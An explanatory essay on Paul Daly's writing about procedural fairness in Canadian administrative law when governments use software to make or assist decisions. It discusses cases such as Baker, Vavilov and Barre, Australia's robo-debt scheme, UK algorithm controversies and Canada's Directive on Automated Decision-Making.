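# Paul Daly on procedural fairness when government decisions are automated

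## What procedural fairness requires in Canadian law

Procedural fairness is the duty of public officials to use a fair process when they decide something about a particular person. In Canada the duty comes mainly from the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, and it applies to decisions ranging from fishing licences to deportations. Officials must at least hear the person's side and keep an open mind, and how much more they must do depends on the decision. Governments now also use software to make such decisions or to help a human make them. Lawyers call this automated decision-making, and it is not obvious what procedural fairness requires when governments use it.

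Paul Daly, who holds the research chair in administrative law and governance at the University of Ottawa, has written about that problem since 2019. He uses the term "artificial administration" for the replacement or displacement of human officials by automated procedures. According to his *Bio*, courts in six countries have cited his scholarship, including his blog, more than 200 times.

### Two ways to attack a decision

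Someone who objects to an official decision can ask a court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the decision was lawful, reasonable and fairly made but does not decide the matter afresh. If the complaint concerns the substance of the decision, the usual test is reasonableness. Court staff explain in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case Law in Brief* (2019) that the official's reasoning must be logical and fit the law and the facts. More than one outcome can be reasonable, and judges must leave a reasonable decision alone even if they would have chosen differently. If the decision is unreasonable, they normally send it back for the official to decide again.

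The staff were summarising the leading case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to Russian intelligence agents living under false Canadian names, and he grew up believing he was Canadian. The Citizenship Act withholds citizenship from the Canadian-born children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his certificate because she thought this exception covered him. The Court found her reading unreasonable because his parents had never held diplomatic privileges and immunities.

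The majority used the case to reset the law. Judges now presume that they should review decisions for reasonableness, and they insist on a single correct answer only where the legislature has indicated that they should or the rule of law requires it, as with constitutional questions. The challenger must show that the decision was unreasonable, which is the first principle Daly lists in *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov*. Where the law requires officials to give reasons, those reasons are their main means of defending the decision.

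As Daly points out in *Unresolved Issues after Vavilov III* (2020), the majority in *Vavilov* confined its framework to the merits of decisions and left procedural fairness to five factors from an older case, *Baker*. Under *Baker*, the judge gives some weight to the official's choice of procedure but makes the final decision on whether the process was fair. A court can therefore overturn a sensible decision because the official never let the person respond.

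The choice between *Baker* and *Vavilov* is not always clear. In 2020, a British Columbia judge applied the *Vavilov* framework to a city's refusal to grant an adjournment, which Daly thought debatable. Daly proposes that courts review the official's explanation of the disputed step for reasonableness if there is one, and apply *Baker* if there isn't. He offers this as a practical short cut and doubts that anyone will find a true definition of "procedure". One drawback is that an official could get more deferential review by writing a paragraph about the disputed step, though that paragraph could then be challenged. If courts adopted the proposal, an official's unexplained choice to rely on software would probably fall under *Baker*.

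### Mavis Baker and the five factors

Mavis Baker, whose case the Supreme Court of Canada decided in *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), came to Canada from Jamaica as a visitor in 1981 and stayed. She supported herself for eleven years as a live-in domestic worker, without permission to work, and had four children in Canada. After the last birth, doctors diagnosed her with paranoid schizophrenia, and she went on welfare for a time. In December 1992 the government ordered her deportation.

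Applicants for permanent residence normally had to apply from abroad. In 1993 Baker asked for an exemption on humanitarian and compassionate grounds so that she could apply without leaving. Her lawyer sent letters from a doctor and a children's aid society about her recovery and her children's dependence on her. An officer refused the request by letter in April 1994, without giving reasons. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent him the notes that another officer, Lorenz, had written for the officer who decided.

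Lorenz had noted, partly in capital letters, her unemployment, her diagnosis and her eight children, four of whom were in Jamaica. He called the case a catastrophe. He predicted that she would strain the welfare system, probably for the rest of her life, and wrote that Canada could no longer afford such generosity.

The legal test for bias is whether there is a reasonable apprehension of it, meaning that an informed observer who had thought the matter through would believe the decision-maker was probably not impartial. The Court held that such an observer would believe this of Lorenz, because he seemed to have reasoned from her being a single mother with a psychiatric illness and several children, and the medical evidence of her progress had not visibly affected his view. Lorenz had only recommended the refusal, and someone else had made it, but the Court held that the decision was still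 unfair because the duty to be impartial binds everyone who plays a significant part in making a decision. It also found the refusal unreasonable because it neglected the children's interests, and sent the case back to a different officer.

Before it considered bias, the Court had to decide how much process the department owed her. It gave a non-exhaustive list of five considerations.

- The nature of the decision and of the process for making it. The closer officials come to what a judge does in a trial, the closer their procedure must come to a trial's.
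- The statutory scheme. People can demand more where the statute gives them no appeal, or where the decision settles the matter for good.
- The importance of the decision to the person. Higher stakes call for more protection.
- Legitimate expectations. An official who has promised a certain procedure, or regularly followed it, will usually have to keep to it. The promise secures the procedure and never a particular result.
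- The official's own choice of procedure. Judges give this weight, especially where the statute leaves the choice open or the body knows its field well.

For Baker, some of these factors favoured a lighter duty and others a stricter one. The exemption was discretionary and an exception to the ordinary immigration rules, and the statute left the minister free to choose a procedure, which all pointed to a lighter duty. But she had no appeal, and the result mattered enormously to her and her children. The Court rejected her argument that Canada's ratification of the Convention on the Rights of the Child gave her a legitimate expectation. It concluded that she had no right to an oral hearing because the chance to put everything in writing was enough.

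### What fairness can include

Ruel (2021), in an article on judicial review after *Vavilov*, lists the rights that fall under procedural fairness, including notice, disclosure, a hearing, a chance to respond, reasons where the law requires them, and freedom from bias. Some people also have the right to a lawyer or to cross-examine.

Notice means telling the person that a decision is coming and what it will depend on. Disclosure means telling her the case she has to meet in enough detail that she can answer it. A nurse who learns only that her regulator has "concerns" has had some notice, but she cannot rebut a complaint without knowing what it contains. The chance to respond may be a letter or a full hearing, and it has to come while the official can still change her mind. Reasons explain why the official decided as she did. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court recognised that the common law sometimes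 requires reasons, and it accepted Lorenz's notes as sufficient, even though the same notes gave rise to a reasonable apprehension of bias.

In law, a decision-maker is impartial if they pass the test that Lorenz failed. Writers on software also use "bias" for two other problems, both different from the legal one. The first is skewed data. Daly notes in *Big Data in Public Administration* (2019) that flawed data produce flawed results, and this can happen even when every official involved has an open mind. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), which Daly cites in *Artificial Administration*, the prison service had used risk assessments built on offenders in general to assess an Indigenous prisoner. The Supreme Court granted him a declaration because the service had breached a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, so he did not have to show that any official was partial.

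Automation bias is a habit of the human user. Daly writes that people who make decisions with a computer's recommendation in front of them are more likely to follow it than to exercise independent judgment. An official with this habit may have no view about the person whose case she is deciding, so an observer might not see her as partial.

Fettering of discretion may be a better legal description of what she does. Officials fetter their discretion when they treat a rule, policy or tool as binding although the law requires them to consider each case. A benefits officer does this if he rejects every late claim under a deadline in the manual and never reads that one claimant was in hospital. Guidelines are lawful in themselves, and officials often want them to help treat like cases alike, but Daly explains that officials must typically listen to someone who asks for an exception. Ruel treats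 fettering as a matter for reasonableness review, but the complaint also has a procedural side, because people can't ask for an exception to a guideline they have never heard of.

Sub-delegation happens when the person whom the law, or the parties to a dispute, chose to exercise a power hands it to someone or something else. A minister who lets a consulting firm decide which licences to revoke has sub-delegated and needs a statute that allows it. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023), Daly says that legislatures in Canada and the United Kingdom have authorised the use of computers for certain decisions, apparently out of concern about sub-delegation. He doubts that such provisions achieve much, because an official authorised to use a computer must still obey the rest of administrative law.

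Two further rules limit what a challenger can find out. Judges normally conduct judicial review on the record, the material that was before the decision-maker. In *Mehrara* (2024), for instance, a Federal Court judge excluded an officer's working notes from Chinook, spreadsheet-based software for processing immigration applications, along with risk indicators and the underlying spreadsheet. Daly recounts in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the judge excluded this material because it was not relevant to the applicants' challenge. The second rule, deliberative secrecy, shields a decision-maker's internal deliberations from the court unless there is reason to suspect unlawfulness. A worker who loses before a labour board cannot make its members testify about how they discussed her case, though evidence that an outsider had dictated the result might change that. Baker could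 prove bias because the department had sent her lawyer the notes on her case, and he could not have learned of the bias from the refusal letter alone.

### The factors applied to two people

The following comparison is an illustration and comes from neither Daly nor a court. A woman in Lagos applies to visit her sister in Ottawa for three weeks, and an officer refuses the visa because he doubts that she will go home. A man has lived in Canada as a refugee for eight years when the minister asks a tribunal to cancel his status, alleging that he lied about his nationality. (*Barre*, a 2022 Federal Court case that Daly discusses, grew out of a proceeding of this second kind.)

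| Factor | Refused visitor visa | Loss of refugee status |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the decision | An officer reads a file and predicts what she will do | A tribunal hears an accusation and a defence, and finds facts about his past |
| Statutory scheme | She has no appeal to a tribunal, but she can apply again | He has no appeal to a tribunal either, and cannot make a new refugee claim |
| Importance | She misses a visit | He may lose his home and face removal to a country he fears |
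| Legitimate expectations | Officers will follow the steps that the department publishes | The tribunal will follow its own rules on notice and evidence |
| Official's choice of procedure | The department decides on paper, to cope with large numbers | Parliament has already required a hearing, which leaves the tribunal less to choose |

Fairness requires different procedures for the woman and the man largely because their decisions differ in stakes, finality and likeness to a trial. Their expectations make little difference. The woman can probably insist on knowing what she has to prove, on an open-minded officer who reads what she sends, and on a short explanation. If the officer suspects that her employer's letter is a forgery, fairness may also require him to put the suspicion to her before he refuses. The man can insist on seeing the minister's evidence before the hearing, in enough detail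 to challenge it. He can also give his own account in person, question the witnesses against him and expect reasons that deal with his answers.

The stakes matter again if either of them challenges the merits of the decision. *Pepa*, a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, concerned a woman who was denied an appeal against her removal from Canada by an immigration tribunal. The law firm Torys explains in *Supreme Court confirms that justification is key in administrative decision making* (2025) that when a decision has particularly harsh consequences for someone, the decision-maker has a heavier burden to show that it best reflects what the legislature intended. A few lines of explanation might be enough to defend the visa refusal, but they are very unlikely to be enough in the man's case.

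## 2019–2020: opaque systems, fettered discretion and the need for human appeal

Daly's first writing on automation, in 2019, asked which government decisions machines should make or help to make. In the abstract of a paper he posted that November, he argued that the norms of administrative law are a useful first step towards an answer. He accepted that software could make official decisions cheaper, more accurate and less affected by human cognitive biases. But he thought some software could not supply the kind of explanation courts expect from officials.

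He framed this as a clash between technologists, who trust correlation, and lawyers, who insist on causation and reasons. Suppose a tax agency's software finds that people who change their phone number twice in a year often under-report their income. The pattern may predict very well and still give the agency no reason to think that a particular taxpayer who changed her number to escape a stalker owes anything. His contrast is a bit too neat, because human officials also rely on correlations. A visa officer who doubts that a young, single applicant will go home is generalising from other young, single people. But he can write that down as his reason, and she can answer that she has a job to return to. For procedural fairness, it matters more that he can give a reason she can answer than that his reasoning is causal.

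In April 2019 Daly predicted that the two ways of thinking would adapt to each other rather than break down when they met, though he admitted that this was a guess. He wanted engineers to do some of the adapting by designing systems that could meet the legal standards of justification, transparency and intelligibility. He thought governments could adopt such systems with much less controversy.

### Three layers of opacity

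The problem is worst with machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from many examples. Drawing on Paul Dourish, who studies computing and society, Daly gave three reasons why outsiders can't see how such systems reach their results.

One barrier is trade secrecy. A company that sells software to a government may refuse to reveal how it works, and then a person scored by the software can't object that her score rests on something false or irrelevant. This barrier can at least be removed. A legislature could forbid such contracts, or a judge might order the company to show the code to her lawyer.

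Seeing the code might not help someone who has lost her benefits much, because few people can read it. She would need to hire an expert, and she probably can't afford one. Daly contrasted the code with the legislative process, which is very complicated but which an outsider could master using the standard manual of parliamentary procedure. He also feared that the experts would form a caste above the public and many of the officials who use the systems.

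Even experts may be unable to explain a score, because a machine-learning system can depend on patterns across millions of examples that nobody can put into words. The official then can't tell the person why she got her score, and any reasons he writes will leave out part of what influenced him. An expert could still test the system from outside, for instance by changing one entry in her file and seeing whether the score changes. That would give her something to argue about, but it falls far short of a statement of the case against her.

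A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) took a much more relaxed view. It argued that a government can always disclose the basic terms of an algorithm's objective function, the goal its designers set for it, and that this satisfies the conventional standards for giving reasons. Such disclosure may be enough to defend the government's choice of system, but it is less convincing as an answer to one person. A visa applicant who learns that the software predicts overstaying knows the department's general concern, but not why it thinks she might overstay.

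### When Daly would accept automation

In the November 2019 abstract, Daly wrote that he had identified conditions in which artificial administration would be appropriate, but he did not list them. One of his examples from that year suggests that automation is more appropriate when everyone can see the rule. Cambridge allocates primary school places by algorithm, and he regarded this as uncontroversial. Parents could check every step of the rule at his own children's school, which gave priority to children in care, then to children in the catchment area with a sibling at the school, then to other children in the area, and so on, with distance as the tie-breaker.

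But a simple rule is not enough. In *Artificial Administration in Action*, Daly described how Australia automated the recovery of overpaid benefits, in what became known as the robo-debt scandal. Officials had long compared the annual income on a person's tax record with the fortnightly income the person had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink. When the figures didn't match, staff called the employer. Under the new programme, people had to explain the mismatch themselves on a website, in some cases with evidence going back to 2010. If they couldn't, an algorithm divided the annual figure by 26 and treated any difference from the reported amounts as undeclared income.

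The calculation is simple, but it gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular work. A labourer might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, lose his job and claim benefits for the second half. He would truthfully report $2,000 a fortnight and then nothing. The algorithm would spread his earnings evenly at $1,000 a fortnight, and so wrongly attribute $1,000 of undeclared income to each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. The agency's output rose from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week. Many people accepted the averaged figure, perhaps because they presumed it was accurate.

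Daly explained the failure with three models of administrative justice from Jerry Mashaw's study of American disability claims. Under bureaucratic rationality, officials gather information and process cases cheaply. Under professional treatment, people such as doctors or social workers apply their professional judgment. Under moral judgment, an independent adjudicator decides. Daly thinks automation tends to push decisions towards bureaucratic rationality. A Centrelink official could have noticed that someone was close to breaking point, or could not read well, and told them what to do next.

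Daly uses the term "administrative justice" for how public bodies treat people, including whether their decisions are correct, whether their procedures are fair and what chances people have to challenge them. This is wider than administrative law, and courts enforce only part of it.

### From guidelines to a duty to understand the tool

Daly also developed a legal argument about fettering, the error of treating a guideline or tool as binding. Daly set it out in July 2020, in the description of a research project. It runs like this:

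1. Officials with discretion may write detailed guidelines.
2. Where there are many applications, a machine could apply the guidelines, possibly with no human involved.
3. Officials must still, typically, listen to someone who asks for an exception.
4. The person must therefore be able to contest the use of the guideline, and perhaps the method behind it.
5. To do that with software, she must be able to understand the technology. The official she deals with must understand it too, and must have the expertise and authority to modify it if necessary.

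The duty to listen comes from established law. Daly draws further implications from it, but cites no court that had accepted them. They are also harder to accept, because someone who asks for an exception does not usually need to attack the rule itself. A claimant who was in hospital when a deadline passed has to know about the deadline, but not why the department chose thirty days. Daly answers that people in the older cases could see the rigid policy they were complaining about, while people facing software generally can't. That is a good reason to make the department tell a claimant what information the tool used and what result it gave, but a weaker reason to require that she understand how the tool works.

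The official's duty to understand the tool needs similar narrowing. Officials rely on laboratory tests without knowing the chemistry. If they had to be able to explain every score, governments could never use machine learning in a discretionary decision, and Daly probably did not mean that, since he thinks automation is appropriate under some conditions. But an official who knows nothing about a tool has no basis for departing from its result, and automation bias makes her even more likely to accept it. A workable duty might require her to know what the tool takes into account, what it leaves out and how often it is wrong. To avoid fettering her discretion, she needs the power to set the result aside in the case before her. She does not need to be able to modify the tool, although someone in the department should be able to repair it if it keeps going wrong.

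Sancho McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, defines discretion as reasoning about the particular case and committing oneself to the result. He argues that an algorithm does neither, because it applies a rule when it follows fixed instructions and is merely random when its results vary unpredictably. In his view, discretion belongs to the people around the algorithm, including those who choose it, design it, enter the data and act on the output. He would let a machine decide only where the legislature has left little or no discretion, as when Vancouver issues a dog licence to any owner who supplies the required information and pays. Deciding whether a dog is aggressive enough to need a muzzle, by contrast, takes judgment.

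Daly argues that officials can turn their own discretion into guidelines and let a machine apply them until someone objects. McCann disagrees. He thinks that only the legislature can remove the discretion, and that otherwise a human must decide every case, using the algorithm as a tool at most. He imagines software that reads adoption forms for an animal shelter and recommends approval, rejection or further review. An employee looks at what the software highlighted, checks the rest of the form for anything that weighs against the recommendation, finds nothing and follows it. McCann says she has exercised discretion. He would worry if her employer made the tool compulsory, or demanded so many decisions a day that she could not manage without it, because she might then stop forming her own opinion.

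His approach protects people who have never heard of the tool, since a human looks at each file whether or not anyone asks. But it would cost a government with millions of files a great deal, and it may cover more decisions than the dog licence example suggests. Daly (2020), in *The Inevitability of Discretion and Judgement in Front-Line Decision-Making*, argued that no legislative text is truly clear and that front-line officials therefore always exercise some judgment. McCann's example is also weak on the point where Daly's argument is strongest, because the person who wanted the dog never learns what the software recommended and so can't point out a mistake in it.

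### Three British systems

In August 2020, Daly's *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* discussed three British systems that public bodies had just withdrawn or changed. One was the Home Office's "streaming tool", which sorted visa applications by how much scrutiny they needed. The department handled about 2.9 million applications in 2015/16, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*.

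Daly relied on UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) for details of the tool, which rated each application green, amber or red. Officers were supposed to spend more time on red files and had to justify approving one to a more senior colleague. Applicants of certain "suspect" nationalities automatically got a red rating. A nationality could join that list if its nationals were associated with many "adverse events", such as overstaying or working without permission, but the Home Office also counted a refused visa as an adverse event. Officers refused more applicants from a listed country because their files were red, and those refusals helped to keep the country on the list, in principle even if none of its visitors overstayed again.

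About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, against 48.59% of red ones. Foxglove, a legal non-profit, supported a court challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and argued that the gap was evidence of confirmation bias, with officers giving more weight to whatever counted against a red file. The gap alone can't establish that, because red files would also have failed more often if the tool had correctly picked out weaker applications. Testing for confirmation bias would require comparing similar files with different ratings. The figures also weaken a simple claim of fettering, since nearly half of the red files succeeded, so officers did not treat the rating as final. A stronger procedural complaint is that applicants could not answer a suspicion they did not know about. Foxglove described the list of nationalities as secret in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist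 visa algorithm*.

The challengers argued that the tool was irrational and discriminated unlawfully. The government had authority to examine some nationalities more rigorously, but the challengers said the ratings had begun to influence the decisions themselves, citing a 2017 inspection report that called the system a "de facto decision-making tool". Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), from the barristers who acted for the Joint Council, describes the case as the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. The success was the Home Office's suspension of the tool from 7 August 2020, before the hearing, so no court ruled on these arguments. EIN, an immigration information service, quoted the department as saying it did not accept the allegations. Daly saw less risk in Canada's visa triage system,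 which sorts files by complexity and so gives officers no obvious cue to refuse.

The second episode involved local councils. Daly quoted a Guardian report that about 20 of them had stopped using an algorithm to flag benefit claims at high risk of fraud. One council had found that its system often wrongly flagged low-risk claims, and another that its system made no difference. Staff double-checked the flagged claims, which could delay payment without the claimants knowing why. Daly pointed out the irony that the human check, meant as a safeguard, slowed these claims down, though he acknowledged that the algorithm might have spared other claimants an investigation.

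The exam grades affected far more people at once. When the pandemic prevented exams from being held in 2020, the education secretary directed the regulator, Ofqual, to develop an algorithm for grading GCSEs and A-levels, which English pupils usually take at 16 and 18. University places depend largely on A-levels. In July, before the results came out, the lawyers Joe Tomlinson and Jack Maxwell warned that the model might mark down strong students at schools where earlier students had done badly. They also doubted that past results could predict much at schools with very small year groups.

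Daly thought this could amount to systemic unfairness, a ground for challenging a whole system instead of one decision. Under the test he took from a 2019 Court of Appeal judgment, a system was unfair if it created a real risk of more than a minimal number of unlawful decisions. A model that misjudged one student would not have met this test, but one that predictably misjudged certain kinds of student might have. The UK Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021, so claimants can no longer rely on the test.

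Daly thought that winning in court would not have helped students much. A judge could have quashed a grade, but the student would then have had no grade to show a university. The remaining remedy, whether a student challenged one grade or the whole system, was a declaration, a formal statement that Ofqual had acted unlawfully. A student could have brought a university into the case, but judges would have been very unlikely to order it to admit her. Litigation can still work without a court order. The government changed how it calculated grades amid a public outcry, after students had only threatened to sue, and the Home Office had given up its visa tool before a hearing. Daly took the three episodes to demonstrate the limits that law places on automation. But no judge had ruled on the visa tool or the grades, so those two episodes are better evidence of what governments will do under pressure.

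Daly argued that administrative justice required letting students appeal to a human, or a panel of humans, who could look at an odd grade and replace it with their own judgment. Even if Ofqual could have defended its algorithm in court, he thought it could not legitimately decide something so important in people's lives without letting a human reconsider individual cases. He had similar concerns about the visa tool and the benefit scoring, where automation had removed human judgment or confirmation bias had tainted it.

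An appeal only helps people who know they have something to appeal. Centrelink's decisions carried rights of review and appeal too, as Daly noted in 2019, but the agency still collected from anyone who did not use them. A student will notice at once if her grade is far below what her teachers expected, but a man who trusts an averaged income figure may not notice a problem, and a visa applicant who never learns that her file was rated red will not either.

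## 2022–2023: the limits of notice, explanation and judicial review

In a paper for an Australian administrative law journal, which he summarised on his blog in May 2023, Daly asked who could hold governments to account for automated decisions. He examined legislation, government policy and judicial review, and concluded that each had important limitations.

### What legislation adds

Few statutes regulate how officials use software. A court may hold that a machine's output is not a decision if no statute authorises automation. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer tried to rely on a computer-generated letter that had waived a tax liability by mistake. Most of the judges held that there had been no decision, because producing the letter had not involved a mental process of reaching a conclusion. Daly points out that a statute authorising automation would undercut that reasoning. The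 reasoning can hurt the people it might seem to protect, since it lets a government disown a letter it sent.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes entirely on its own, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover software that only helps an official decide. It also has exceptions, including where the person consents or where legislation authorises the automation and provides suitable safeguards. Williams (2022), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that people dealing with public authorities are seldom free to refuse consent, so authorities can rarely rely on it and will usually need legislation.

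Daly thought the GDPR gave people no free-standing right to an explanation beyond high-level information about the system. That view now needs updating because, according to Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice arguably confirmed a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025.

### How the Directive works

Canada's federal government has relied on a policy, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. It covers software that makes an administrative decision about someone or helps an official to make one. A department must complete and publish a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it starts using a system. When Daly wrote, the questionnaire had 48 questions about risks and 33 about measures to reduce them. The current version has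 65 and 41, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

The answers about risk add up to at most 169 points. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can take 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. If a benefits tool scores 90 points, or 53%, it is Level III, where a human must make the final decision. With the deduction it falls to 45%, which is Level II, and the software may decide alone. The department might have earned the deduction with consultations, audit trails and privacy safeguards, which are worth having but don't make the benefit any less important to the person claiming it. The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a department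 that knows little about its system's risks may get a lower score.

Level I is for decisions whose effects are slight, brief and reversible, and Level IV is for those whose effects are very serious and permanent. Under the text the government adopted in April 2023, a department did not have to give notice at Level I. At Level II it had to post a plain-language notice wherever it offered the service, and at Levels III and IV it also had to publish a description of the system. A general explanation of common results was enough at Level I. At the higher levels, the department had to give an individual explanation to anyone it refused a benefit or service or took regulatory action against.

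### Daly's objections and the later amendments

Daly's most important objection on procedural fairness is that the Directive's focus on notice understates the duty to give people a meaningful opportunity to respond. A woman might read on a website that software helps to assess claims for hardship payments. She would then know that a tool exists, but not that it has wrongly recorded her as employed, and the Directive does not require anyone to ask her about this before refusing her claim. The common law may still require it, so a department could follow the Directive exactly and still act unfairly.

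Daly also objected that departments owed a full explanation only for negative decisions, although bias or legal error can affect approvals too. If a tool quickly approves applicants from favoured countries, everyone else waits longer or faces closer scrutiny, and nobody could detect that from the refusals alone. Even a refused applicant gets the explanation only after the official has decided, so it may help her to appeal but comes too late for her to answer the case against her.

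In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed many changes. Departments would have to give notice at every level, and ways to challenge a decision would have to be timely, effective and easy to access. Explanations would become much more useful because refused applicants would learn the main factors behind the system's output and how officials had used it. However, only people facing a negative decision would get an individual explanation, and the draft did not add a chance to respond before the decision. It would also remove the duty to release government-owned source code.

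At least part of this revision went ahead. By October 2025 the official page about the questionnaire cited a reporting provision that was in the draft but not in the 2023 text. The page uses different numbers from the draft for several other provisions, so the final wording may differ too.

Daly's other objections have had mixed results.

| Daly's objection | Later position |
|---|---|
| The Directive covers only services to the public | It now covers decisions about federal employees |
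| It covers only new systems | It also covers older systems that departments significantly modify |
| It does not bind the provinces | It still doesn't, and the Canada Revenue Agency is also outside it |
| It does not anticipate sub-delegation | Departments must consult their lawyers early, including about whether they have the authority to automate |
| It ignores automation bias | The 2024 draft told departments to record when humans override the system |
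| It provides no sanctions | The 2024 draft added compliance reports and a public annual summary |

The first objection was already out of date when Daly posted his summary. The government had recognised the gap in its 2022 review and widened the scope in April 2023, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) confirms that employees are covered. A record of overrides could be valuable, because if it showed that officers almost never disagreed with a tool, the department would have reason to suspect automation bias. Daly slightly overstated his case on sanctions, since the 2023 text let the Treasury Board respond to non-compliance with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. But those measures operate inside government, and a refused applicant cannot enforce them.

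Daly also doubted that the Directive would have prevented something like Australia's robo-debt scandal. The agency could reverse a mistaken debt, so the questionnaire might not have rated the system as high-impact, in which case no human would have had to make the final decision. The 2025 guide also excludes systems that merely automate calculations, so a department could argue that the Directive doesn't cover dividing someone's annual income by 26. The better answer is that the averaging replaced an official's judgment about when the person had earned the money, which would bring it within the Directive.

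### *Barre*: a success for judicial review

Unlike the Directive, judicial review lets the affected person force the government to answer. Daly uses *Barre v Canada* (2022) to show how well this can work. The Minister of Public Safety asked a tribunal to cancel the refugee status of two women who had said they were Somali. He alleged that they were Kenyans who had come to Canada on study permits under other names, and produced photographs of the Kenyan students for comparison. The women objected that the comparisons probably came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women and other women of colour. The tribunal rejected this objection and cancelled their status.

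Justice Go of the Federal Court quashed the decision, mostly because the tribunal had not adequately explained why it refused to inquire into the minister's alleged use of the software. The known risk of misidentification made this failure especially serious, and the tribunal should not have admitted the comparisons without qualification. Daly counts the case as a success because the court protected both the fairness of the process and the reasonableness of the result, although software was only one part of the process.

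On his account, the ruling was mainly about how the tribunal had handled an objection, which is much narrower than a right to inspect any software the government uses. The two women also had unusually good opportunities to object. They had seen the photographs and could argue about them before a tribunal, which had to give reasons that a judge could examine. Someone who doesn't suspect that software affected her case can't raise the objection that succeeded in *Barre*.

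### Where judicial review falls short

The first limit Daly identifies is the scope of judicial review, which does not cover questions of administrative justice that go beyond the law. Judges are also unlikely to examine a system that only produces approvals, because successful applicants have nothing to challenge.

Many government uses of software never trigger the duty of fairness. Daly (2020) inferred that Canada's telecommunications regulator was mining the public's spam reports to decide where to direct its enforcement staff. A company that the software picked out would normally have no complaint in administrative law when the regulator opened a file on it, because the duty begins only when the regulator takes concrete steps towards a sanction. Daly thinks a court might intervene earlier if a pattern of evidence showed that enforcement breached rights, for instance by targeting a particular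 group, but outsiders can rarely get that evidence. The Directive may apply before a court would intervene, since the government lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct among the decisions it covers.

The second limit is the record, which omits much of the relevant information about a tool. Daly argues that the record must show how the work was divided between the human and the machine. His example of the difficulty is Canada's triage of temporary visa applications. According to Nalbandian's *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021), the first two systems, for online applications from China and India, date from 2018.

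As Daly described the process in 2020, the immigration department first sets aside complex cases for officers to handle in the traditional way. Software then sorts the rest, automatically approving eligibility for the simplest applications and sending the others to officers. A separate process covers admissibility. People Canada has approved for a visit in the previous ten years are among those who may get the quicker route, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

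In 2020 Daly thought that labelling files by complexity would not obviously trigger confirmation bias, though he warned that the system could be unlawful if the labels affected how closely officers scrutinised the files. He held the same view in 2023, but explained how bias could still arise. Officers might learn to recognise the features of simple files and concentrate on the rest. If they received only the harder files, they might also come to expect problems, scrutinise each application more closely than before and perhaps lean towards refusal.

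For example, suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them don't qualify. An officer who reads every file finds a problem in one out of ten. If software approves 600 of the good applications, she finds a problem in one out of four. The remaining applicants haven't changed, but she may now read each file more suspiciously. The effect could also go the other way, because an ordinary application may look strong next to difficult ones. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same files in mixed batches and in batches of hard cases. A judge reviewing one refusal can't run that test, because the record contains nothing about the files the officer never saw. Daly adds that judges may lack the necessary expertise.

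The department maintains that its software never refuses an application and that officers control every final decision, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Daly's worry would remain even if that were entirely true. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told the outlet that she had seen language about risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. She also pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. Her experience shows how little an applicant would have to put before a judge, though not how often triage changes a result. Even when such material exists, a judge may exclude it, as happened in *Mehrara*.

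Remedies are the third limit. An order for a new decision is of little use to someone who needs an answer immediately, and the students whom Ofqual's algorithm had marked down could have expected only a declaration.

### Lord Sales on adapting judicial review

Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, is more hopeful that courts can adapt. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) proposed changes to how judges handle evidence. English courts rarely order disclosure in judicial review. They rely instead on a duty of candour, which obliges a public authority to explain the relevant facts even if they damage its case. Sales would apply this duty before a claim begins, because claimants need to know how a system works to show that they have an arguable case. He would also admit more expert evidence and, where necessary, let lawyers cross-examine the experts. If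 there were signs of a systemic problem, the court could require the authority to explain the system's operation and results beyond the case at hand.

That would partly solve the record problem. An immigration department could check whether officers became more likely to refuse similar files after triage began, which an applicant cannot do. But someone must still notice signs of a problem and bring a claim, normally within three months. Sales would extend the deadline more readily for opaque systems, which would help people who discover the tool late. His proposals also rest on English procedure, so a Canadian court would have to find its own way to obtain the same information.

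Sales is less wary of triage than Daly. He suggests that where an official has discretion, the rule against fettering may allow AI only as an aid, and he gives as an acceptable example a triage system that flags files for closer human attention. The official would need to exercise meaningful oversight, have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data. A Canadian visa officer could meet all these conditions and still be influenced by having seen only difficult files.

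Courts are usually suspicious of reasons that officials produce after making a decision. Sales thinks judges should be more willing to consider such reasons if nobody gave any at the time and the software could not easily have supplied them. He thinks judges should take particular care if the responsible official can't explain the result either.

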